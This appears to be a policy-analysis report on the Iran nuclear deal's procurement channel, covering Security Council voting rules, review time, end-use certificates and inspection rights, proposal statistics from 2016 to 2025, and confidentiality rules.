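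One member could not reject a recommended sale alone, because a resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member could therefore veto a resolution against a sale, but could not use its veto to stop the sale itself. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), an individual member could request a vote, in which case it was expected to explain its objection, and could also ask for an informal meeting. The sale was approved unless the Council adopted a rejection by the end of the fifth working day.

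The same document may have caused some of the confusion. For its general work under the resolution, the Council aimed to decide by consensus under a "no-objection procedure", in which one member's objection normally holds up a decision. But the document covers the procurement channel in separate paragraphs, which follow paragraph 16.

Albright and Stricker expected the United States to block military sales at the Council. That holds only for proposals returned without a recommendation, so it does not apply to the milling machine. In *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*, Lincy and Mostatabi (2018) wrote that the United States, as a permanent member, "may still weigh in" on any proposed transfer. That is true if weighing in means giving an opinion or asking for a vote. The Washington Institute came closest to the text when it wrote that only a Security Council resolution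 could undo an approval.

Paragraph 16 also applied to negative recommendations. A refusal stood unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it, which any permanent member could veto. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and, before May 2018, the United States could therefore refuse a proposal in the working group and then veto any attempt to overrule them. The Council could in principle have overruled Germany or Iran, which had no veto.

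If the Council approves the export of the milling machine, it sends Germany an approval letter with a reference number. The exporter can send a copy with the shipment and show it to customs officers. If the licence number, contract date or transport details are still missing, Germany must provide them before the machine leaves.

### What the United States lost in May 2018

Until the United States left the JCPOA, it could stop the milling machine by refusing it in the working group. Afterwards, it needed eight other Council members to vote with it for a rejection within five working days, with no veto from Russia or China. The Washington Institute concluded that the United States would have to rely on the remaining members of the working group to refuse.

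This was still possible, because only one of them had to agree. The United States also still saw every proposal, because the Secretariat sent each one to all Council members. In paragraph 17, the Council invited its members to provide information and opinions on proposals and encouraged the Joint Commission to consider them. American officials who suspected the car maker could therefore warn Britain, France or Germany at the start of the review, but they could no longer act on the suspicion themselves if all three disagreed.

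The working group continued to review proposals with six voting members. Outside the channel, the United States could use its own sanctions, which were due to resume in November 2018 and covered Iran's car industry. A German machine-tool company with American customers would probably have worried more about those sanctions than about a vote in New York, which is partly why states later made so little use of the channel.

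### Whether the reviewers had enough time

Officials from the six powers told Albright and Stricker that each of their agencies typically had one to five days to review a proposal. In that time an agency might have to find out who owned the car maker, whether its managers had made illicit purchases before and whether the factory could use such a machine. Albright and Stricker thought this led to hasty decisions, and expected the problem to be worse for buyers who had previously been under sanctions or had suspected links to Iran's military.

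The figure is plausible, but the JCPOA did not impose it directly. A government that passed the file to five agencies in turn could give each four of the first review's 20 working days. If it sent the file to all five at once, each could have most of the 20 days. Albright and Stricker do not explain how governments divided their time, so some of the time pressure may have come from their own procedures. The number of files was not the cause, since 18 proposals in 18 months averages one a month. The harder problem is that investigating an unfamiliar company in Iran can take more than a month, even for an agency with no other work.

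There are two replies to the criticism. Any member that was short of time could ask for ten more days and refuse the proposal if it still had doubts. The proposing state could then resubmit, and the refusing government could send that state questions. Albright and Stricker accepted much of this. They recommended that the United States and its European partners refuse automatically whenever they had not had time to investigate, and noted that resubmission would give them more time.

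The companies would bear most of the delay. If a member refuses the milling machine during the first 20 days, the Council confirms the refusal about ten working days later, after the period for requesting a referral. A second 20-day review and the Council's final step take another 25 working days. The sale then takes at least 55 working days, or 11 weeks, when it could have taken five weeks, and Germany also needs time to answer the questions. An exporter could probably accept that for an expensive machine, but it would be less acceptable as a routine, particularly as the resolution favoured approving proposals that fitted the deal.

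Governments rarely refused a proposal formally. The Washington Institute counted three refusals and seven withdrawals among 37 proposals by June 2018. Some of the withdrawals may have followed a warning that a refusal was coming. So few refusals could mean that reviewers usually had time to resolve their concerns, or that they let doubtful sales through.

The replies are convincing when the buyer is already under suspicion, since an agency that recognises the car maker's name can ask for an extension or a refusal within a day. The replies are much weaker when the buyer is a well-disguised front. A reviewer has to notice something wrong before asking for more time, a hurried check is likely to miss it, and the sale goes ahead if nobody notices.

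The exporting state was the best safeguard against this, because it could investigate before the review period began. Germany's licensing officials were experienced and could spend months examining a difficult buyer. A proposal from a country with weak export controls might have reached the working group without any serious examination. Albright and Stricker's other remedy, extending the review period by several weeks, would have helped most with those proposals, but the Joint Commission could not have adopted it without Iran's agreement.

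### Electronic forms and past refusals

The members also disagreed about how states should submit information. According to Albright and Stricker, Western governments wanted a compulsory online form when they were setting up the channel, but Russia objected and the UN did not require one. States emailed their proposals, and the working group only encouraged them to use a machine-readable format. Albright and Stricker compared this to ordering from Amazon by emailing a scan of a handwritten order, which the company then has to retype. Retyping takes time and introduces mistakes, and a wrong digit in a machine's specification could change whether it is on the list. They accepted that the system was manageable while there were few proposals. Because there was only one a month, the dispute had little practical effect.

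The dispute over past refusals was more serious. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse to export listed dual-use goods or unlisted goods. If France had once refused to sell the car maker a similar milling machine, Germany would have to ask France why before selling the company one. Albright and Stricker report that Russia proposed deleting all the past refusals concerning Iran, but they don't give Russia's reason.

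The governments could have kept the records of old refusals and noted the reason for each. There was reason to treat these refusals with caution, since many must have dated from the ban, when a government might refuse a sale because the law required it, without suspecting the buyer. Albright and Stricker note that some of the early proposals appeared to involve equipment that Germany had refused to export before the deal and could now sell. But deleting all the records would also have removed the refusals that rested on evidence, such as a car maker's earlier attempt to buy centrifuge materials. Those would have been especially useful to an agency with only a few days to review a file.

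Albright and Stricker wanted the application form to show whether any state had previously refused the sale and, if so, whether the proposing state had consulted that state. The form as revised in September 2016 has no field for this, though a government could mention a refusal under "additional information". The six powers all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and could search their own records, so the field would mainly have saved them time. A proposing state outside the group might not have known what to enter.

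A field on the form for past refusals would also have had a drawback that Albright and Stricker do not discuss. Iran received every proposal, so it would have learned which of its companies other governments had refused to supply, and could have used a different company for the next order. The six powers could have avoided this by sharing the information among themselves, outside the file.

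## Checks on the goods after delivery

If the Council approves the German milling machine and it arrives at the Iranian car factory, Germany must report the delivery, but the channel's rules don't require anyone to inspect the machine afterwards. The safeguards against diversion (moving the goods to a user or use other than the declared one) are the promises in the end-use certificate and Germany's right to check that Iran is keeping them.

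### What the certificate was worth

The buyer had to state on the Joint Commission's model certificate which of four things it planned to do with the goods: use them as delivered (as the car maker would), build them into another product, resell them to named users, or show them at a trade fair without keeping them.

The other options made goods harder to follow. Under the notes to the application form, a buyer who planned to build frequency changers into larger machines was to give details of the finished product instead of the location, so an inspector might have had to trace the finished machines. A trading company buying for resale could take delivery as long as it named the final users. Albright and Stricker wanted the United States and its allies to announce that they would block every sale to an Iranian trading company.

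The Iranian government's signature on the certificate was unusual. The end user normally signs such an undertaking, according to *Updated* (Stewart, 2016), an article King's College London published the day after the channel opened. Because an Iranian official also had to sign, the Joint Commission could hold the government responsible if anyone diverted the goods.

According to the United States, carbon fibre and aluminium alloys had reached Iran without approval. Iran replied that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval. King's College London's *Latest report of the UNSG on UNSCR2231* argued that Iran's government could not claim to be unaware of the imports, because it had to issue a certificate for each one. This goes too far, because a certificate shows that the ministry knew of a purchase, but a company buying outside the channel could have imported the goods without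 one, and the ministry might not have known.

The certificate was weak evidence of what happened to the goods because the people who signed it had an interest in the sale. When Iran's atomic energy organisation bought something for itself, it could sign both as the end user and as the authority confirming the use. The UN Security Council had kept that organisation under an asset freeze until the channel opened. The industry ministry was further from the nuclear programme, but its officials might have known little about a company beyond what the company told them. Stewart also worried that the power to issue certificates would encourage corruption and profiteering. He suggested that the Joint Commission monitor who held that power and whether they had links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

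An honest official could also have unknowingly certified false information. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Iran Ballistic Missile Procurement Advisory*, issued with three other departments, lists falsified documents and layers of intermediate transactions among the methods Iran's missile buyers use to hide the end user. The advisory concerns missile purchases rather than the procurement channel, but the two involve some of the same goods.

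The certificate was useful in practice because it gave inspectors a described item, an address and a stated use to check. Inspectors could not check some of its promises this way. An inspector checking the promise about copies, for example, might find the original milling machine in its place but learn nothing about a copy in another city.

### Who could inspect what

The EEAS text of Annex IV divides the right to inspect according to which list the goods are on. But the resolution required the exporting state to have a right to verify the use and location of "any supplied item", which was a broader right than Iran had agreed to give.

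| Goods | Right the exporting state had to hold | Inspection Iran accepted in Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, approved | use and location | IAEA access to the intended place of use |
| Part 2, approved | use and location | exporting state may verify the use |
| Unlisted, approved under the catch-all rule | use and location | none specified |
| Exempt from approval | use and location | none specified |

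The arrangement was strongest for Part 1 goods, because most of them would have gone to declared nuclear sites where the IAEA already had inspectors. Stewart expected the agency to check only some imports, as part of its existing inspection plan. The agency's right of access covered only the place where Iran said it would use the goods. If an item was missing, inspectors might have needed the deal's separate procedure for access to other sites. When a dispute under that procedure reached the Joint Commission, five votes could decide it, so Iran could not block a decision alone.

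Most proposals were for Part 2 goods, including all ten that Albright and Stricker counted in the first five months of 2017. Germany would notify the IAEA that the milling machine had been delivered, but Annex IV gave the agency no access to it. Only Germany had a right of access, and using it would mean sending people to an ordinary car factory.

Iran's promises were weakest for unlisted goods. If Germany had had doubts about Model B, the frequency changer just below the list's threshold, and had submitted it under the catch-all rule, the model certificate would have given German officials no right to inspect it. The certificate's inspection clauses mention only Part 1 and Part 2 goods, so Germany would have had to negotiate an extra promise from the buyer and the ministry to satisfy the resolution.

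Exempt goods fell outside Iran's promises for a different reason. Annex IV limits both inspection rights to goods "imported following the procedure" for approval, and exempt goods did not go through that procedure. This gap probably mattered less, because the IAEA could already inspect Bushehr, Arak and Fordow as declared nuclear sites.

The Joint Commission would also lend experts to take part in an exporting state's check if that state asked, or if the commission thought it necessary when approving the sale. The experts had no right to carry out an inspection of their own. Annex IV does not specify who would employ or pay them.

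### Why an exporting state might not inspect

The exporting state had to be able to use its right to verify, so it should arguably have worked out before shipment how it would do a check. But the Procurement Working Group required only a tick on the application form to confirm the right. Details of any planned check were optional, and the group kept this approach in its 2017 guidance. Under the Joint Commission's rules, Germany and Iran also had to agree on how to carry out a check, so Iran could delay one by disputing the arrangements without denying the right.

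A useful check would also take some skill. For the milling machine, an inspector could compare the serial number with the export papers and look at what the machine was cutting. That would show where it was on the day of the visit, though the factory could still use it for something else the following week. Carbon fibre is harder to check because the buyer uses it up. The inspector would have to compare the amount delivered with the remaining stock and the products made, and judge whether the company's waste figures were plausible. A small licensing office might have nobody who could do this.

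The Joint Commission's experts could have made up for an exporting state's lack of skill, but not for its unwillingness to inspect. The state would pay for the trip and gain little if everything was in order. If the goods were missing, it would have a dispute with Iran and have to explain why it had supported the sale. Stewart warned that checks could take a lot of resources, and that some states might choose not to export goods that needed them.

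Albright and Stricker doubted that many countries would send teams to check the goods, and gave China as an example of a state that might not be diligent. But Albright and Stricker (2018) reported in *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update* that China had not used the channel at all, so it had no approved sales to check. Most of the early proposals came from Germany, so a lack of will or of Iranian cooperation was a likelier obstacle to checks on those sales than a lack of competence.

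If Germany did not inspect the milling machine, no other government had the right to. Even if the British government had suspected the car maker throughout the review, it would have had no way to see the machine after approval.

### The record of end-use checks

By August 2017, Albright and Stricker had found no reported case of a country checking the use of goods sold to Iran. That was early, since several of the 12 approvals had come only that year and some of the goods may not have arrived. Three of the first 16 proposals were for exhibitions, after which the goods would normally leave Iran. There was more to inspect by June 2018, when the total of approved proposals had reached 24, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report on Security Council Resolution 2231*.

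The Joint Commission's eighth report, which covers the second half of 2019, does not mention end-use checks, though it gives details such as the number of working group meetings held since the channel opened (49). The Facilitator sent the report to the Council with the *Letter dated 4 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019).

The omission is only weak evidence that no checks took place. The commission's rules required its reports to list proposals and their outcomes, and including any other subject needed the consensus of the working group's members, including Iran. An exporting state had no duty to tell the group about a check or its findings. A German official could have visited the car factory in 2018 without the visit appearing in any public document. It is therefore uncertain whether any state ever inspected goods sold through the channel,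 and the other governments in the working group could not count on knowing either.

An approval shows that no member of the working group objected to the declared use, but without a known check after delivery, it gives no evidence that the buyer kept to that use.

### Whether other governments should have been able to inspect

Albright and Stricker proposed that any member of the working group be allowed to check dual-use goods sent to Iran, and that it report the result to the Security Council and the IAEA. The United Kingdom could then itself have visited the car factory. This would have addressed the main weakness of the existing rules, which let a government that had already supported the sale decide whether to inspect. It would also have spared a reluctant exporting state the cost of inspecting.

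As worded, the proposal would have extended the right to Russia and China, whose conduct Albright and Stricker distrusted, and even to Iran. A favourable report from a government that had not looked carefully could have made it harder for another government to insist on a second visit. Elsewhere in the report, Albright and Stricker refer to checks by the seller or "a trusted member" of the six powers, which is closer to what they seem to have wanted. But Russia and China would have been very unlikely to agree to a rule that excluded them as untrustworthy.

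The change needed Iran's consent, and Iran would have had several reasons to refuse. Many of the goods were going to car, oil and pharmaceutical companies with no declared nuclear work. The change would have let American or British officials into these sites, and Iran could reasonably have suspected them of collecting intelligence. The resolution emphasised that the IAEA should protect commercial and industrial secrets, but it contained no similar safeguard for visits by rival governments.

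Iran had also resisted inspectors from the IAEA itself. In *Assessing the Iran Deal*, his testimony to a US House committee, Albright (2017) described Iran's continuing refusal to let the agency visit military sites and interview personnel. Albright was a critic of how the deal was working, and the requests he described dated from before the JCPOA and concerned suspected weapons work. Iran's refusals suggest that it would have resisted a general right for foreign governments to inspect its factories, though they are not direct evidence of how it would have responded to a request to see a milling machine.

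Exporting states might have objected too. A German manufacturer would have had to warn its customer that officials from up to six other governments could ask to see the machine. The customer might then have preferred a supplier willing to sell outside the channel. A French inspector visiting the factory could also have learned about a German competitor's products and prices. The German government might have taken a British visit as a sign that Britain did not trust German licensing officials.

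Albright and Stricker also suggested encouraging the IAEA to ask for access to Part 2 goods as part of its ordinary safeguards work. The agency had trained inspectors and already received notice of the deliveries, so it was better placed than most governments to check the goods. But its job was to verify Iran's nuclear commitments, and it would have needed some reason to connect a site such as a car factory with those commitments. The working group's later documents kept the existing division of responsibility. In a revised edition of the notes to the certificate, the EEAS still said the right to verify Part 2 goods belonged to the exporting state.

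The members could have achieved much of this without changing the rules. Albright and Stricker recommended refusing any proposal that lacked adequate assurances about verification, including a scheduled visit. The United Kingdom alone could have held up the milling machine until Germany and Iran agreed on a date for the visit. It could also have asked for a British engineer to take part as one of the Joint Commission's experts, and for Germany to share the results.

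Iran would have had to accept these terms in each case, but it had more reason to do so before the machine was delivered than afterward. Albright told the House committee that there was no mechanism for making Iran return improperly obtained goods. He was discussing unapproved purchases, but Annex IV also has no procedure for recovering an approved machine from a buyer that misuses it. If a German inspector found the machine missing from the factory, Germany could complain to the Joint Commission and stop selling to the car maker, but it would probably not get the machine back.

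## How many proposals were made, and why so few

States submitted 52 proposals in the channel's first five years, or fewer than one a month. Submissions rose slowly to a peak of 13 in the half-year to June 2018, fell to none in the second half of 2019 and recovered slightly in 2020. This timing helps to test explanations for the low numbers, because a cause present throughout cannot by itself explain a sudden fall.

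### The count by half-year

The table draws on the six-monthly reports of the Facilitators, the Secretary-General and the Joint Commission. The columns from "Total" onwards are running totals since January 2016. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Period | New proposals | Proposing states | Total | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–July 2016 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
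| July 2016–Jan 2017 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Jan–June 2017 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| June–Dec 2017 | 8 | – | 24 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Dec 2017–June 2018 | 13 | 3 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| June–Dec 2018 | 5 | 1 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Dec 2018–June 2019 | 2 | – | 44 | 29 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| June–Dec 2019 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Dec 2019–June 2020 | 4 | – | 48 | – | – | – | 1 |
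| June–Dec 2020 | 4 | 1 | 52 | – | – | – | at least 1 |
| Dec 2024–May 2025 | 0 | 0 | at least 52 | – | – | – | 0 |

The row for June 2017 combines several reports. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2017) gives the outcomes of the ten new proposals. The table counts the two left over from January as approved by the Council, which is an assumption. The figure of four proposals for the first half of 2020 comes from subtracting the other periods' counts from the total of 52.

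Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, gave the Council that total in a December 2020 briefing, reproduced in *Letter dated 24 December 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (Matjila, 2021). She counted four new proposals since the summer. The *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (UN Security Council, 2020) records three, all from one state, perhaps because it covered different dates.

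The Council had refused three proposals by June 2018, according to the *Fifth six-month report of the Facilitator* (van Oosterom, 2018), although some published counts give two. The *Fourth report of the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2017) had already recorded three refusals by December 2017. There had been none by 14 July 2017, so all three came within five months, while the United States was still in the working group.

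*Seventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019) records a fifth refusal, of a proposal that a state submitted after mid-December 2018. The United States had left by then, so one of the remaining members must have blocked the proposal.

By December 2019 the Council had approved 30 of the 44 proposals, or 68 per cent, and refused five. States had withdrawn the other nine, and the totals do not show why. According to Oyarzun Marchesi's dates, the state that made the first proposal withdrew it after 36 days. The working group's first 20 working days had probably run out by then, so at least one member had apparently not been ready to approve it.

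These totals exclude requests under the separate rules for arms and missile goods, which states used even less. One state proposed an arms sale in November 2016 and still had no reply from the Council two months later. *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019) reports that a Council member submitted a missile-related proposal in August 2019, which failed after three other members asked for it to be denied.

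### What states wanted to sell, and to whom

Proposals were confidential, so most public knowledge of the goods comes from officials Albright and Stricker interviewed. The goods included machine tools, carbon fibre and capacitors, and the buyers included car, oil and dental companies. The capacitors on the Part 2 list release stored electric charge in a very short burst, which some lasers and the firing circuit of a nuclear weapon need.

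Few proposals were for the nuclear programme itself. *Second six-month report of the Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017) lists the five proposals from the second half of 2016, and only one was for goods on the Part 1 list. A state submitted it on 15 November and the Council approved it on 28 December. It may have been Russia's sale of yellowcake, since natural uranium is on the Part 1 list and only one of the first 16 proposals named the nuclear industry as the end user.

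Russia was paying for heavy water that Iran could not keep. The deal set Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required it to offer any excess for sale abroad. The payment helped Iran stay within that limit, which gave the other governments a reason to approve it.

Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium, in what appears to have been an ordinary sale. That was far more than Iran could use under the deal, since it was enough to make roughly 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and Iran's limit was 300 kg. This may be why the six powers advised Kazakhstan not to submit a proposal. Kazakhstan followed their advice, so the table does not include the largest sale that anyone is known to have considered.

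Germany made about two thirds of the first 16 proposals. By July 2017, according to the United Nations, 15 of the first 18 had come from the Western European and Others Group, the UN regional group that includes Germany. The other three came from the Eastern European and Asia-Pacific groups. Only five states had submitted a proposal by June 2018, and no others had by the end of 2019.

Germany's large share of the proposals has two plausible explanations. Germany makes many of the precision machine tools that a car factory would want, and its companies and licensing officials had long experience with export controls. A country with similar exports but a weaker licensing system might have made fewer proposals.

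China's lack of proposals is harder to explain. China had extensive trade with Iran, a large machinery industry and a seat in the working group, but had submitted no proposals by March 2018. Its work on the Arak reactor was exempt, which explains some of the gap, but not the absence of any proposals for ordinary factory equipment. Either Chinese companies sold Iran none of the listed goods in more than two years, or some sold them without approval, and the number of proposals is not enough to tell which. Since China submitted none of the early proposals and Iran was the only other member of the nuclear deal in the Asia-Pacific group, at least one early proposal came from an Asian state outside the deal.

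### Why the channel had a slow start

Many sales to Iran did not need approval. Goods below the control lists' thresholds, like most of those in the earlier seizures, fell only under the catch-all rule, and there is little sign that states used it. Cardi, van Oosterom and Pecsteen de Buytswerve described 25 of the first 44 proposals by type, each time as involving goods on the two lists. That wording may be standard and omit an occasional unlisted item, but if it is accurate, the catch-all rule produced few proposals or none.

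Companies also needed time. When the channel opened, an exporter still had to find an Iranian buyer, agree a contract and satisfy its own government before that government could submit a proposal to the Security Council. One proposal in the first six months, followed by five and then ten, is roughly what such delays would produce.

It is also what one would expect if companies were slowly learning the rules. The United Nations reported in December 2017 that there was still "a general lack of understanding" of the resolution, especially among companies. UN staff formed this impression at meetings to publicise the rules, where they would have met many people who needed an explanation. Information was at least easy to find, since the UN's web pages on the resolution had 70,000 views in the first six months, though many of the readers were probably diplomats, journalists and researchers. States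 submitted one proposal in that period.

The small number of proposing states is better evidence that ignorance of the procedure mattered. Most of the growth before 2018 came from a few governments that already knew the procedure, and others may have stayed away throughout because they did not. But the timing does not show whether a country made no proposals because its companies did not know the rules or because they had nothing to sell.

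The Secretary-General's report also attributed the low number of proposals partly to political uncertainty. In October 2017 President Trump declined to certify that the suspension of American sanctions was justified, which put the future of the deal in doubt. Over the following months, states submitted more proposals than in any other half-year, which suggests that uncertainty was not a strong deterrent. Some companies may have hurried to obtain approval before sanctions returned.

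Banks were another obstacle. An exporter with the Council's approval still needed a bank to accept the Iranian buyer's money, and many banks avoided Iran even while the deal was working. Their reluctance would have held down the number of proposals from the first day, but proposals still rose for two years. Some approved sales may also have failed because no bank would handle the payment, and the table would still include them because it counts approvals.

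The average time from submission to decision changed little while the number of proposals rose and then collapsed, so the length of the review does not explain the changes in use. The average was 46 calendar days in July 2017, just under 51 in June 2018 and 50 in December 2019. A wait of about seven weeks may still have deterred some exporters throughout the period.

A low count could also mean that the channel was working by deterring buyers with something to hide. Governments sometimes dropped a sale before making a proposal, as with Kazakhstan's uranium. Deterrence is nearly impossible to measure for the dual-use goods that made up most of the trade, because buyers who stay away leave no record. The busiest half-year came right after the three refusals in late 2017, so either the refusals concerned unusual cases or they deterred only the buyers the reviewers wanted to deter.

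The dates alone are not enough to single out any of these causes. Thresholds, contract times, ignorance, cautious banks and deterrence would all have kept the number of proposals low before May 2018, and they could all have operated at once.

### What changed in May 2018

After leaving the deal, the United States reimposed its sanctions in two stages, on 7 August and 5 November 2018 (van Oosterom, 2018, *Sixth six-month report of the Facilitator*). The number of new proposals fell from 13 in the half-year ending in June 2018 to five, two and then none in the next three half-years. The five proposals all came from one state (UN Security Council, 2018, *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council*).

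The drop is steep even when measured from an earlier year, with states submitting about 18 proposals in 2017 and two in 2019. The figure of 13 would exaggerate the fall if companies had been rushing to beat the sanctions.

Reviewers did not become stricter as the number of proposals fell. Of the 13 proposals that states submitted in the half-year before mid-June 2018, the Council eventually approved eight and refused one, and states withdrew four. Of the seven submitted between then and the end of 2019, the Council approved six and refused one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that proposals were few because there were few willing sellers and buyers.

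American sanctions are the most likely reason so few proposals were made. They covered the car industry, a frequent buyer, and an approval letter from the Security Council gave an exporter no protection against them. In a June 2019 letter that Pecsteen de Buytswerve summarised, Russia accused the United States of an "overt threat" of sanctions against exporters and governments that were complying with a Council decision. Iran had written the month before that the sanctions were interfering with the channel. Both governments had an interest in blaming Washington, and Pecsteen de Buytswerve's summary mentions no particular sale that failed, but the dates support their claim.

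The other explanations fit the fall in proposals poorly. Companies did not become less aware of the rules in the summer of 2018, and the working group was by then preparing more publicity. Fear of refusal should have eased, because one of the governments most likely to refuse a sale had just left the group. If that fear had been holding back many applicants, some of them should then have applied.

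Timing cannot show how the sanctions had their effect. They could have deterred the exporter, its bank or its insurer, or left the Iranian buyer too poor to order. When Iran began to abandon its commitments in May 2019, it gave the governments still in the nuclear deal 60 days to meet their obligations, "especially in banking and oil fields". European governments set up a company, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, to help traders settle payments with Iran. In December 2020 the EU's ambassador to the UN, Olof Skoog, was still describing its potential. Payment was evidently a serious problem, but the sanctions had made it worse, so after May 2018 banking problems and sanctions are not really separate explanations.

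Some buyers may also have responded by going outside the channel. This would have reduced the number of proposals just as abandoned sales would, so the count alone cannot show how much trade stopped and how much continued without approval.

### Why exempt transfers continued

States went on notifying the Council of exempt transfers while proposals dried up.

| Half-year to | New proposals | Notices: light-water reactors | Notices: Fordow | Notices: Arak |
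|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2018 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| June 2019 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2019 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

States sent 17 notices and seven proposals in the last three of these half-years. Notices also fell after June 2018 but then held roughly steady.

The comparison is a rough test of the sanctions explanation, because the United States treated the two kinds of trade differently. In May 2019 it announced that work at the Arak reactor, Fordow and the existing Bushehr reactor could continue for renewable 90-day periods. It had no similar policy for trade such as a German milling machine going to a car factory. The exempt trade continued while the rest disappeared, as one would expect if sanctions were the main obstacle.

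The American waivers cannot fully explain the difference between the notice and approval routes. The waiver for Bushehr expired at the end of August 2020 and Washington announced no extension, according to DiCarlo's briefing in Matjila. States still sent five notices in the second half of 2020, and eight more in the months after June 2022. Part of the explanation is that Bushehr's main supplier is a Russian state company with a long-term contract, which had less to fear from the United States than a private exporter with American customers. Sending a notice was also easier than obtaining approval.

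### The recovery of 2020 and the last years

About eight proposals arrived in 2020, even though the full range of American sanctions was in force and had made such sales unattractive to most exporters. The UN Security Council reported that the working group recommended approval of two proposals in the second half of the year, one of them carried over from the first half. The three new proposals the group reviewed in that period came from a single state, so the recovery may have depended on one government, or even one company, with little business in the United States. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking this.

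After that, the channel seems to have been nearly idle, judging by the volume of official correspondence. Van Oosterom sent 81 official messages to governments and the working group's coordinator in the half-year when states made 13 proposals. The Facilitator's office sent four in the second half of 2023, according to the UN Security Council (2023). Each proposal required several messages, and notices of exempt transfers could generate messages too, so those four could account for one or two proposals at most.

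The working group had met 99 times by 26 May 2025, including five times in the previous six months, when it had no proposals to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). It held the first 49 meetings by early December 2019, during the years when states submitted 44 proposals. In the other 50, it dealt with the eight proposals of 2020 and any that came later.

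The members spent some of this time discussing "practical measures" to keep the channel working, as they had since January 2019, when few proposals were arriving. Russia wanted arrangements to protect exporters from American sanctions and presented a plan to the working group. The 2025 report still records only that members had proposed and discussed such measures, so they had probably not agreed on anything that would reassure a company. The meetings did keep the procedure available in case the United States returned to the deal, as the remaining members hoped.

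For these last years, the timing no longer points to one cause, because American sanctions remained in place but Iran's conduct had also changed. By late 2020 Iran held about 2,443 kg of enriched uranium, some twelve times the deal's limit, and was enriching above the permitted level. A government asked to support the sale of carbon fibre or a precision machine tool had much more reason to refuse than in 2017, and exporters could foresee that. Later, a company whose order was not urgent could wait, because the requirement for the Council's approval was due to end in October 2025.

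## What was published and what was kept secret

If the working group had refused the German milling machine in late 2017, the public record would have shown only one more refusal in a half-yearly total, and not what the item was, which country wanted to sell it, who objected or why. Iran's government would have known all of this, except perhaps the reason.

### The confidentiality rules

Annex IV made the working group's business "subject to the confidentiality procedure of the UN". The Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* applied that clause by requiring each party to the deal to prevent unauthorised disclosure of the information in a proposal, including the supporting documents and anything the proposing state added later. The parties also could not use the information for commercial advantage. The EU coordinator marked each file "PWG in Confidence"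 before passing it on.

The statement bound only the parties to the deal, not the exporting company, its Iranian customer or an outside state such as Kazakhstan. It protected the contents of proposals but did not mention the group's decisions. It set no penalty and left each government to apply its own laws. Because it covered only "unauthorised" disclosure, a government could presumably allow its own officials to disclose the contents of proposals.

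The UN Security Council filled most of these gaps in January 2016, when its members agreed to keep confidential any documents "created by, transmitted to or sent from the Council" under the new arrangements. That covered proposals, approval letters and refusals. If a member asked for a vote against a recommended sale, its communications would not become official documents, so outsiders might never learn of the objection. Council members also met to review the Secretary-General's six-monthly report before its release.

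Keeping proposals confidential was one of the first Facilitator's priorities, according to *Letter dated 25 July 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016). His office handled them under the UN's general rules, set out in *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (United Nations, 2007). Under these rules, the UN's work should in principle be open, and staff should classify documents only where disclosure could do harm. Commercial information qualifies if its release would damage somebody's financial interests. But the rules also protect anything a third party sends "under an expectation of confidentiality", which covers a whole proposal, even if most of it is harmless.

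Under UN rules, the archives automatically open records marked "confidential" after 20 years, while officials review "strictly confidential" ones individually at that point. The first proposal, from April 2016, could therefore become public in 2036 if it is marked "confidential" and no legal promise to the sender prevents its release.

### What the reports contained

The Joint Commission's internal rules required the coordinator to send the Council a list of all new and pending proposals every six months. For each proposal, the list had to give the recommendation, or the status if the group had not finished, and record whether the Joint Commission itself had reviewed it. The commission did not include these rules among the documents it asked the coordinator to publish. The Washington Institute's *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal* describes the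 IAEA's release of eight of the commission's documents in December 2016, which is probably when the rules became public.

The public reports gave much less detail. The Joint Commission's fifth report, sent to the Council with *Letter dated 12 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator* (van Oosterom, 2018), covers the channel's busiest half-year in a few sentences. The group held seven meetings, with the IAEA attending one, and reviewed 13 proposals from three unnamed states. It recommended eight for approval, the states withdrew two, and three were still under review. The report does not list the proposals. The coordinator may have sent the Council a separate confidential list, or the group may have thought a list unnecessary because Council members already had every file.

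The Facilitators sometimes published more. Cardi's report on the second half of 2016 gave the dates of individual proposals and the control list the goods were on. The UN Security Council's *Reports by the Facilitator* also records an open briefing in July 2017, with presentations by the Facilitator and the working group's coordinator. The regional breakdown of proposals and the 46-day average come from the UN's slides from that month.

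The secrecy was selective. In his first report, Oyarzun Marchesi listed the contents of an arms cache that a naval patrol had found on a boat, including 1,500 Kalashnikov-type rifles and 21 heavy machine guns. For the channel's first proposal, he gave only the dates on which a state had submitted and withdrawn it. The Joint Commission's report published by the UN Security Council (2016) does not even name a state that asked a routine question about goods going to Iran temporarily, calling it only "one State".

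The table shows who could learn what about a proposal under the rules.

| Information | Iran's government | Council members | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proposals and outcomes | yes | yes | yes |
| Goods, exporter and buyer | yes | yes | no |
| Which government refused | yes | those also in the working group | no |
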